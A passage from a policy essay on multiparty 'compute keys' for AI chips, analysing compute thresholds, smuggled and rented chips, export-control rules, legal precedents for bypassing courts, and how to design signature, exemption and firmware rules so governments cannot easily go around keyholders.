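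More training now takes place after the first large run, particularly through reinforcement learning. American and European rules both count this later training, but the total has become a less reliable measure of a model's abilities. The same amount of computation may improve a model much more at one stage than at another, and developers keep finding ways to get more from it, so two models with equal totals can have very different abilities.

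This gap was unintended. Legislators chose training compute as a proxy for something they could not measure in advance, and it became a worse proxy as the technology changed. The SAFE AI Act would partly address the problem by letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so this proposal comes closest of the three to rationing compute.

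The gap would matter more for keyholders than it does for today's regulators. If keyholders approved only training runs, they would have no say over who ran millions of copies of the finished system. The chips could in principle require signatures for running models too, but a law would then need a second threshold for a workload that runs constantly and is mostly harmless.

### Secrecy, small developers and a clear line

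The main argument for exempting national security is secrecy. A public report on what a military model can do would help an adversary, and knowing that a defence ministry had started a very large training run might help too. Armed forces also have other supervisors, including parliamentary committees, inspectors and military lawyers.

Secrecy is a good reason to limit publication, but a weaker reason to have no outside review. The American surveillance court has read classified applications since the 1970s. The July FRONTIER Act would let developers remove national-security details from public reports while giving verifiers the full versions, so its drafters evidently thought outsiders could handle sensitive material. The usual supervisors also failed to stop the wiretapping programme for years, partly because few of them knew about it.

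The need for speed is a better reason to exempt military operations than to exempt training. A commander can't wait for several institutions to approve each use of a model during an attack. But the most capable models take months to train, as Belfield notes, so a review lasting a few days would rarely matter. A law on keyholders could exempt urgent military operations and still require approval for the military's largest training runs. If it exempted everything the government lawfully did, it would not cover the leaders best placed to use AI to seize power.

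Thresholds clearly benefit small developers. Belfield expected that only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and thought compliance would cost little compared with training. A university department or a new business would have no compliance work. When sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Obernolte's office similarly argued that tying the rules to heavy AI spending would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

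Legislators know that this leaves some risks uncovered. The findings in one bill before the Illinois General Assembly state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Legislators have deliberately chosen to regulate the largest developers first. That is reasonable if they return to the subject in time, but a threshold that officials can only raise makes it harder for them to do so.

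Revenue tests can exempt developers of powerful models from some duties, probably unintentionally. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell yet would not qualify, however powerful its model was. A government laboratory probably would not qualify either, since it has no sales. These developers would still have the basic duties if the law otherwise applied to them, but they would not need an annual audit or a published safety framework. A better definition of the developer would not solve the separate problem of chips that no rule covers.

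The other main argument for a fixed compute threshold is clarity. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but may not learn what a model can do until training has finished. If the law applied to "dangerous" models instead, companies could not plan, and officials could favour some companies over others. Keyholders would need advance notice most, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists.

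The EU's AI law shows that a compute threshold can trigger advance notice while officials can still add models that fall below it. However, one institution controls both the threshold and the additions, which is a weakness if the aim is to divide power. If one official or agency could raise the threshold for keyholders' approval, or declare that a workload did not count, it could exempt a training run without asking any of the keyholders.

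## AI chips outside the rules: smuggled, rented abroad, undeclared or scattered

No AI chip on sale today checks for keyholders' signatures. Even if a law required the check tomorrow, chips already in use would lack it until their owners replaced them. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that these chips amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

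Someone who wanted to avoid the keyholders would need only a small part of this stock. Most public estimates of chips outside a rule concern American export controls on China, because researchers have tried hardest to count chips there. These estimates suggest how large the gap in a key system could be, though they don't measure it directly.

### Seven keyholders and 100,000 uncovered chips

Suppose a group of countries appoints seven keyholders, and a large workload runs only if five of them sign. Someone who wants to train a model that the keyholders would reject could try to capture them, but would need five to sign, so three firm refusals would block the attempt. The same person could bypass the keyholders, without any signatures, if they found enough chips that the rules don't cover.

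Suppose also that the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold in several American laws, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum. 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Uncovered chips working together | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
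| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 660,000 | 4.4 days |

The calculation does not depend on the number of keyholders. Requiring all seven signatures instead of five would make capture harder but would not change any figure in the table. The keyholders might not even learn of the run, just as the American surveillance court received no applications for the NSA's wiretaps.

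The developer would need about 8,000 chips to finish within a year. If a system left only a few hundred chips uncovered in any one place, training on them would take a decade or more, and the model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. But this margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, it could finish in 29 days with 10,000 chips. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

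### Chips diverted past export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

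Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated chip smuggling in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates.

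The detection rate is the weakest part of this method, since nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at a lower total of 452,000, but both estimates build on the same earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

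Two alleged schemes make up most of Epoch AI's list. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. Journalists have reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, cannot account for chips equivalent to about another 111,000 H100s. Either quantity would be enough for the 29-day run if the chips ended up in one place, but nobody has shown that they did. Courts had not tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

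A lock inside the chip would make smuggling less useful. A smuggled chip works today as soon as someone installs it, but a locked one would still need the keyholders' signatures, and without them the new owner would have to break the lock. Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. That standard works only if an inspector eventually examines the chip, and inspectors are unlikely to see a smuggled one.

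### Chips rented in other countries

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known clusters, including a very large one in Johor, Malaysia, and estimated others from tender documents and news reports. It then increased the total to allow for undiscovered clusters.

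King gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. The upper figure is everything available for commercial rent worldwide minus the chips American AI laboratories use, so it is a ceiling on what China could rent. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end. Cloud companies could settle the question from their own records, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would answer.

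Chinese companies have legally rented AI chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas data centres for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between them and China. That delay matters less if the whole run takes place inside one Malaysian data centre, because the developer only has to send in the data and instructions and retrieve the results.

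### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American law permitted the rentals because of how officials defined an export. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2022 controls applied to shipments of chips, so they did not cover renting chips that stayed in place.

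The bureau narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

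Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), the economist Garcia Herrero considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

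The drafters anticipated some ways around the rule. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives centres that already served such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau threatens to restrict future shipments because it can't switch off chips that are already abroad, in Malaysia for example.

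Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. The bureau chose these five countries because it saw a high risk that chips would go on from there to unauthorised destinations.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see online. The bureau does not consider them the same kind of threat. But a company such as ByteDance both recommends videos and trains language models, and can use similar chips for both. Someone has to decide which of the two a rented cluster is being used for, and the customer and the data centre will usually know before any official does.

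The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide licence applications case by case. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but that it had not become law. A later administration could therefore loosen the rule without asking Congress.

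It is too early to judge the rule by its results. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. Its competitor Z.AI might have to postpone its next flagship model until 2027. But that model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing others from training on their models' answers.

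Data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The article also reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Losing Chinese demand would lower prices, but the bureau published the rule only on 16 November, so the fall may have begun before then and for other reasons.

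### Clusters that governments do not declare

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many AI chips governments hold in secret, and the figures for the whole market give only a rough upper limit. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remainder, nearly six million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI laboratories, Chinese firms, universities and governments.

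A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 0.5% of the world's stock. The range in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is thirteen times the size of that cluster, so nobody could find the cluster by adding up sales and looking for a shortfall.

Instead of using a secret building, a defence ministry could rent a closed section of a commercial data centre whose location and size are publicly known. Inspectors could count the chips there without learning what the ministry used them for. If the law on keyholders exempted national security, as many AI laws do, the ministry wouldn't need to hide how it used them.

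### Older chips and chips from other makers

Even a law without exemptions would have to wait for new hardware. Estimates collected by Ansari suggest that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering on their chips, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Multiparty control could take longer, since Ansari rates it as less mature than metering.

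Companies would keep buying unlocked chips in the meantime. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would quadruple during 18 months of development and grow to about forty times its size during four years. Finishing the design quickly would therefore greatly limit the number of unlocked chips.

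If growth continued at this rate once every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up about one-fortieth of the total after four years, but their number would fall only as they wore out. If the unlocked stock had grown from 20 million to 80 million H100-equivalents before the first locked chip went on sale, it would be enough for 800 clusters like the one in the example.

Old chips also stay useful after newer ones come out. IFP, an American think tank, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were already a generation behind. Cloud companies eventually replace old chips to save electricity, but a buyer who wanted to avoid keyholders would have good reason to keep them running.

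Ansari suggests a partial remedy for the years of waiting. Regulators could adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips for data centres that cooperate. For less cooperative owners, manufacturers would develop a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip.

Manufacturers outside the agreement would have no reason to add a lock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Huawei is a minor competitor. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had already produced chips equal to about 904,000 H100s, most of them Huawei's. Those chips could supply nine clusters of the size in the example if they performed as advertised, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. Ansari adds that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced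 chips, and that this period may last no longer than the development work.

### Training across distant sites

Scattered chips help with a bypass only if they can train the same model together. Large companies already spread training runs across their own sites, using very fast private connections. Microsoft, for example, announced in November 2025 that it was linking data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia to do this.

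Training runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. In late 2024 Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Volunteers' machines trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers described in March 2026, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That run used nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

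Someone who wanted to bypass keyholders would therefore do better with a few large sites outside the rules than with thousands of small ones. That could change if training over the internet keeps growing so quickly. A rule that covered only large clusters would then miss more and more of the compute that mattered.

### Finding chips and gathering them

A registry would record each chip when it left the factory and whenever it changed hands. Officials could compare these records with the chips that owners showed them. The suspicions about Megaspeed rest on such a comparison. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. A registry would help less with chips sold before it began, unless their owners declared them.

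Location checks could show whether a registered chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. The check does not show what the chip is computing, and a chip that stops replying may have been smuggled abroad or just switched off.

Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them would need around 140 megawatts. Electricity meters can detect a load of that size, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared building. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need less than 2 megawatts and be much easier to miss, but it would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

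Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection today. But it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and no published study shows how many false alarms it would raise. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise the work, and it becomes less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers. Inspectors could visit a suspicious site to check whether it was training AI, but only if its government let them in.

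A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require member countries to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites, where inspectors would monitor its use. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computation that would take 16 H100s about five years. The treaty is meant to stop the most dangerous AI development altogether rather than to divide the power of approval. But a key system could include similar sites for older chips that have no lock, since guards and inspectors can control those chips without one.

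Barnett and Scher, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, made the case for such controls in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They argue that humanity should be able to halt AI development on demand, and consider an eventual halt the most credible way to avoid extinction. They list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their own preferred scenario. They also acknowledge that governments can see large AI projects fairly easily today because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, and that this may not last. They and their co-authors on the treaty thought its measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them at once, but saw no political will to do so.

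Ansari is more sceptical about the hardware, because the features a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia opposes remote off switches altogether, and argued in 2025 that building one into chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. A lock that needs several signatures differs from an off switch, but an attacker who found a flaw in it might still be able to stop many chips at once.

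Gathering chips in a few places would create another problem for a system meant to divide power. Chips spread across hundreds of sites in many countries are hard to monitor, but they are also hard for any one government to seize. If most of them were in a dozen guarded buildings, the governments controlling those buildings could take the chips by force and try to disable their locks afterwards.

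## What the cases share, and how compute keys could be made harder to go around

The bypasses in Hungary, Pakistan, the United States and the AI industry differ most in how many people had to agree to them and how they ended.

| Who lost a say | Move | Who could make it, and how | What they kept | What reversed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Constitutional Court | Exemption for tax and budget laws | Two-thirds of parliament, by constitutional amendment | Review on four groups of rights and on procedure | A new two-thirds majority, after almost 16 years |
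| Pakistan's Supreme Court | Transfer of constitutional cases | Two-thirds of both houses, by constitutional amendment | Most civil and criminal appeals | Nothing so far, after a year |
| US courts (Guantánamo) | A prison outside US territory, then an exemption | The president, by choosing the site; later Congress, by ordinary law | The power to rule on their own jurisdiction | The Supreme Court, after more than six years |
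| US surveillance court | Wiretaps without applications | The president, by secret order | All its formal powers | Press disclosure, which led to a partial return after five years |
| US Merit Systems Protection Board | Reclassification of jobs | The president, by a list under a 1978 law | Appeals from other employees | Nothing so far, after six months |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board | A test without review | Microsoft, with no legal instrument | Its role in other releases | Nothing; the claim became public about a year and a half later |
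| Anthropic | A change of supplier | The Pentagon, by contract | Control of its own models | Nothing so far |

In nearly every case, the people who wanted a decision could also change the limits of the body in their way, or judge for themselves whether those limits covered what they were doing. The Pentagon is a partial exception because it could not change Anthropic's terms, though it could choose a supplier they did not apply to.

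The bypasses that needed the most votes were also the easiest to see. Anyone in Hungary or Pakistan could read the amendment that took the cases away, while the wiretaps stayed secret for four years. Hungary's bypass lasted longest even though it was public, because undoing it took the same two-thirds majority as making it, and no other party won one until 2026.

Guantánamo is the only case in which judges whom the government had tried to avoid ended the bypass themselves. In the other cases, the remedy came from voters or journalists, or has not come. The table can't show how often bypasses succeed, because it leaves out attempts that failed early, such as Hungary's plan for separate administrative courts.

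### Who decides where a body's power ends

A court that can rule on changes to its own powers may be able to keep them, as Austria's Constitutional Court did in 2001. The case began in 1998, when a General Electric company complained to a review board in Salzburg that a provincial hospital had wrongly given a competitor the contract for two MRI scanners. When the dispute reached the Constitutional Court, the judges doubted that an administrative board could lawfully overrule the provincial government. They had already annulled a similar rule for federal contracts.

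Parliament acted before the judges could decide. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2001) recounts that a new section 126a of the Federal Procurement Act declared that the provinces' existing rules on such boards did not violate the constitution. Parliament gave the section constitutional rank and set it to run from 1 January 2001 to 31 August 2002. For those twenty months, the Court would have had to treat the rules as valid, whatever it thought of them.

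The Court annulled section 126a that October, the first time it had found a constitutional provision unconstitutional. According to the Austrian Constitutional Court's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Law*, a short public account of the case, the judges held that Parliament could not suspend the requirement that ordinary laws comply with the constitution. They left open whether voters could do so in a referendum.

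Parliament's motives seem to have been harmless. The governing parties lacked a two-thirds majority, and all the parties agreed to keep the old rules until they could write a new procurement law. The rules also subjected provincial governments to an outside check. The Court left Salzburg's rules generally in force until the end of September 2002, a month longer than Parliament had asked for. The ruling therefore changed little about how hospitals bought scanners. But it established that even a brief, well-meant shield was unlawful, so judges in a later case would not have to guess at a government's intentions.

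British judges cannot annul an Act of Parliament, but they have protected their jurisdiction by reading Acts narrowly, a practice the UK Supreme Court traced back centuries in a 2019 judgment. In an 1841 case, magistrates in Cheltenham had decided a point in a local tax appeal by eleven votes to eight, and three of the eleven were partners in a company that owned an affected property. A statute barred the higher courts from taking up such cases, but the judges intervened because they thought no statute could remove their duty "to see justice executed". In 1910 Lord Justice Farwell gave a more general reason, which was that a tribunal with limited powers would be "autocratic, not limited" if it had the final say on where the limits lay.

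The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this reasoning in *Anisminic* (1969). Egypt had seized the company's property during the Suez crisis of 1956, and a British commission refused it compensation after misreading the rules on who qualified. An Act barred courts from questioning the commission's determinations. The Law Lords held that a determination based on such an error was void, so there was no determination for the Act to protect.

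Parliament later used broader words for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The statute said that no court could question the tribunal's decisions, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), four of seven justices held that even this wording did not protect decisions that were wrong in law. Lord Carnwath said that more explicit wording, covering any "purported" determination, might have worked. He and two colleagues also thought that courts, not Parliament, should ultimately decide how far Parliament can exclude review. Lord Sumption dissented because the tribunal was itself an independent judicial body, and he thought that was enough to satisfy the rule of law.

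In 2022 Parliament used the missing word, "purported", to stop courts from reviewing the Upper Tribunal's refusals of permission to appeal. The tribunal hears immigration appeals, among others. Since 2011 courts had reviewed these refusals if a case raised an important point or there was another compelling reason. An official review put the success rate of these challenges at 0.22 per cent, although other researchers disputed the figure and a minister later gave 3.4 per cent. The new section 11A made the refusals final, said that no error would count as exceeding the tribunal's powers, and defined "decision" to include "any purported decision". Courts could still intervene in a few situations, such as bad faith or a fundamental breach of fair procedure.

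The Court of Appeal upheld section 11A in November 2023, in an Albanian woman's asylum case. *Ouster Clause Redux* (Murray, 2023) sets out the judges' five reasons. The judges stressed that the section left some review in place, that it protected an expert judicial body, and that its wording dealt directly with the *Anisminic* argument. The UK Supreme Court (2024) refused to hear a further appeal. Its *Permission to Appeal decision* called the challenge "hopeless" and distinguished section 11A from the total exclusion of review that Lord Carnwath had discussed.

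Parliament therefore took more than fifty years to find words that the judges would accept. It has also used similar words to protect people who are not judges. Murray points to the Illegal Migration Act 2023, which applied them to immigration officers' decisions to detain people. *Local islands of law* finds a "proof of concept" for shielding the executive in the Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022, which stops courts from questioning even the limits of the power to dissolve Parliament.

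*No Superior Form of Law?*, a comment on an earlier case about section 11A, recommends judging such clauses by the clarity of their wording, how much review they exclude, whose decisions they protect, and their effect on basic rights and the wider legal system. On that approach, even with the same wording, a clause protecting a defence minister's list of exempt AI workloads from review would be much harder to justify than section 11A, because the minister would be deciding how far a check on the government extended.

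### What a lock changes

A legal duty to obtain keyholders' approval would resemble the duty to apply to the American surveillance court. An official could ignore it, run the workload and defend the decision later. If the chips could not run workloads the keyholders had not signed, an official who ignored the keyholders would be unable to start the training.

But chips can't interpret rules as judges do. A judge can decide that "decision" excludes unlawful decisions, or that a naval base in Cuba does not count as abroad. A chip checks a signature, a number or an entry in a list. If the list exempts workloads with a certain label, the chip will run anything with that label. Whoever writes the list can exempt a workload without forging a signature or breaking the chip's lock.

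The most detailed published designs would let people rewrite such a list after the chips were in use. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip together with a guarantee processor, a monitoring device that could also enforce a set of rules. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". One possible rule would require several states to approve a large training run.

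Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the features that an update would need. Together they suggest a procedure like this:

1. Someone drafts a new version of the rules as open-source code, so that outsiders can check what it does.
2. The stakeholders named in the existing rules examine the draft and sign it if they agree.
3. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures and installs the new version only if there are enough.
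4. Afterwards the processor rejects older versions, so nobody can bring back a looser set of rules by reinstalling it.

Different kinds of update could require approval from different people, and an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates. The ability to change those rules works like the amendment clause of a constitution. Anyone who could pass one update to the rules could give themselves control of all later updates, much as Fidesz used one election victory to rewrite the limits on Hungary's Constitutional Court.

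Chips that check their firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) normally accept only versions signed by the manufacturer. If an AI chip needed no other signature, the manufacturer could remove the keyholders from the system by signing new firmware, and its government could order it to do so. To prevent this, the chip would have to require the keyholders' signatures as well as the manufacturer's.

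Engineers could instead make the keys permanent. One design that Ansari reviews spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip and stores the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This would prevent a government from replacing the keyholders, but also prevent anyone from removing a keyholder who had lost or sold a key. A guarantee processor avoids this problem and is easier to protect physically, although Ansari warns that it creates a single point of failure.

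*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes guarantee processors as still conceptual and recommends working on simpler measures in parallel. For example, an offline licence would allow a chip a certain amount of computation before it needed another licence, and a fixed set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a limited group of other chips.

### The easiest way in

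Suppose five of a country's seven keyholders must sign each large AI workload. The drafters of the law concentrated on the signatures. For convenience, they let any four keyholders exempt a category of workload, let the commerce minister raise the size above which workloads need signatures, and left firmware updates to the manufacturer.

| Way to run a workload that the keyholders would reject | Approval needed under the first draft | Approval needed after a redesign |
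|---|---|---|
| Have it signed | 5 keyholders | 5 keyholders |
| Exempt its category | 4 keyholders | 5 keyholders |
| Raise the threshold above its size | The minister | 5 keyholders |
| Install firmware without the requirement | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and 6 keyholders |

Under the first draft, someone with the minister's support would not need any keyholders. Requiring all seven signatures for each workload would not help, because the minister could still raise the threshold. The redesign helps because every route now requires at least five keyholders. Changing the firmware requires six, since it could affect every later decision.

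Probably the most important rule for a key system is that an exemption should need at least as many approvals as the use it permits. Without this rule, most other safeguards depend on the goodwill of whoever grants exemptions.

Under the rule, a defence ministry would have to describe a secret project to the keyholders, at least in outline, before it could obtain an exemption. Guarantee processors might reduce how much it had to reveal, since they could prove that a model had used less than a certain amount of compute without disclosing the exact figure. Even so, some governments would refuse to join. Drafters might have to choose between a system that covers the armed forces loosely and a stricter one that the most powerful countries stay out of.

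### Further rules and their costs

Every large workload could need signatures by default, unless it appeared on a published list of exceptions. A developer could then not escape the requirement by inventing a category that the drafters had never considered. People with new and harmless uses would have to wait for signatures or a change to the list. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a tolerable increase in costs from the hardware would be 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Delays would be an additional burden. A size threshold would exempt most users, but it would have to count the pieces of a split workload together.

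Exemptions could also end on a fixed date. Austria's section 126a had an end date, whereas Hungary's exemption depended on a level of debt that the country never reached. A guarantee processor could enforce a date automatically if it had a clock that its owner could not reset, and Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their requirements. But an expiry date does little if the person who benefits from an exemption can also renew it, as President Bush repeatedly did with the wiretapping programme. Renewal should therefore need the same approvals as the original exemption. This would mean repeated work for the keyholders, who might start approving renewals without reading them, and a useful exemption could lapse at a bad moment.

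Someone also has to settle disputes about whether a workload is covered. If developers decide, they can relabel their work to avoid coverage. Keyholders would have less reason to accept a misleading label, so they could decide first, with the workload on hold during the dispute. Farwell's objection would then apply to them, since they would be setting the limits of their own power and might gradually extend it to ordinary computing. A court should therefore be able to overrule them. Its powers of review should probably be broader than those section 11A leaves the courts over the Upper Tribunal, because the keyholders might include regulators and auditors with no judicial training. The developer would still face a delay even when it was right.

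Exclusions from court review can accumulate without much notice. Donahue cites law professor Laura Dolbow's catalogue of 190 provisions in American statutes that expressly stop courts from reviewing agency actions. *No Superior Form of Law?* reports that a search of British legislation for the phrase "questioned in any court" produced 38 results. Most of these provisions may be reasonable individually, but few people would know how many there are if scholars had not counted them.

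Officials could publish quarterly counts of how many AI chips need signatures, how many are exempt, and how many have stopped reporting. A sudden rise in exempt chips would alert legislators and journalists even if they knew nothing about the projects involved. Armed forces would object that the figures would help rivals estimate how much compute they have. Publishing only national totals would partly address this objection but make small diversions harder to spot. The counts would also miss undeclared chips.

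Choosing keyholders from several legal systems would be the strongest protection, and politically the hardest to achieve. Pakistan's parliament could move constitutional cases from one court to another because both were subject to the same constitution. No single parliament could do this to keyholders in four countries. If five of seven keyholders had to sign and no country had more than two, no country could approve or block a workload alone. At least three countries would have to agree to a workload, although any two with two keyholders each could block it.

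Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect this kind of hardware to have its most distinctive advantages in international governance, where no single authority has everyone's trust. But foreign institutions could then veto a country's own research, and rival governments might trade approvals for concessions on unrelated matters. A government would still physically control the chips on its territory, so the arrangement would depend on locks that could withstand a determined state.

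### Emergencies and missing keyholders

Keyholders will sometimes fail to answer because of illness, a cyberattack, a war or a political boycott. If each of the seven had a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable on a given day, independently of the others, fewer than five would be available on about 2.6 per cent of days. At least one would be unreachable on 52 per cent of days, which would prevent action on those days if all seven had to sign. In practice, absences would often coincide, since a war or a network failure could cut off several keyholders together. Deputies with their own keys would help, as long as a deputy could not sign while the principal was available and opposed.

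Firmware updates create a more serious risk. To keep chips secure, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block any chip that had not received an update within, for example, three months. If five of seven keyholders had to sign each update, any three could stop every covered chip in the country within three months by not signing. That is far more power than they would need to refuse a dangerous training run, and it would give a government a strong reason to get rid of them.

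If no response comes, the chips should therefore neither shut down nor unlock. It would usually be safer to keep the existing rules in place, so that large new workloads still wait for approval and everything else keeps running.

The drawback is that chips would keep running with known security flaws. Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval requirements for different kinds of update, so three keyholders might be enough to approve a security fix that did not change the rules. Someone would have to check that a supposed fix contained no hidden exemption, which is one practical reason to make the code public.

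A government facing a pandemic or a large cyberattack could need a great deal of compute within hours, which might require a faster procedure. The law could let three keyholders approve an emergency workload for 72 hours, with a public notice soon afterwards. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 100,000 chips would provide about 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. This is a tenth of the total in that example, so a single emergency approval would not be enough to train such a model from scratch.

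But ten approvals in a row would be enough, so a second one should need the usual five signatures. No emergency approval should be able to change the list, the threshold or the keyholders. These limits would work less well for finished models. A government that already had a powerful system could do a lot with 100,000 chips in three days, and in the worst case could carry out much of a coup. The law could reduce this danger by allowing far fewer chips for running models than for training them, but that might also hold back a legitimate response.

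### The democratic case for taking powers away

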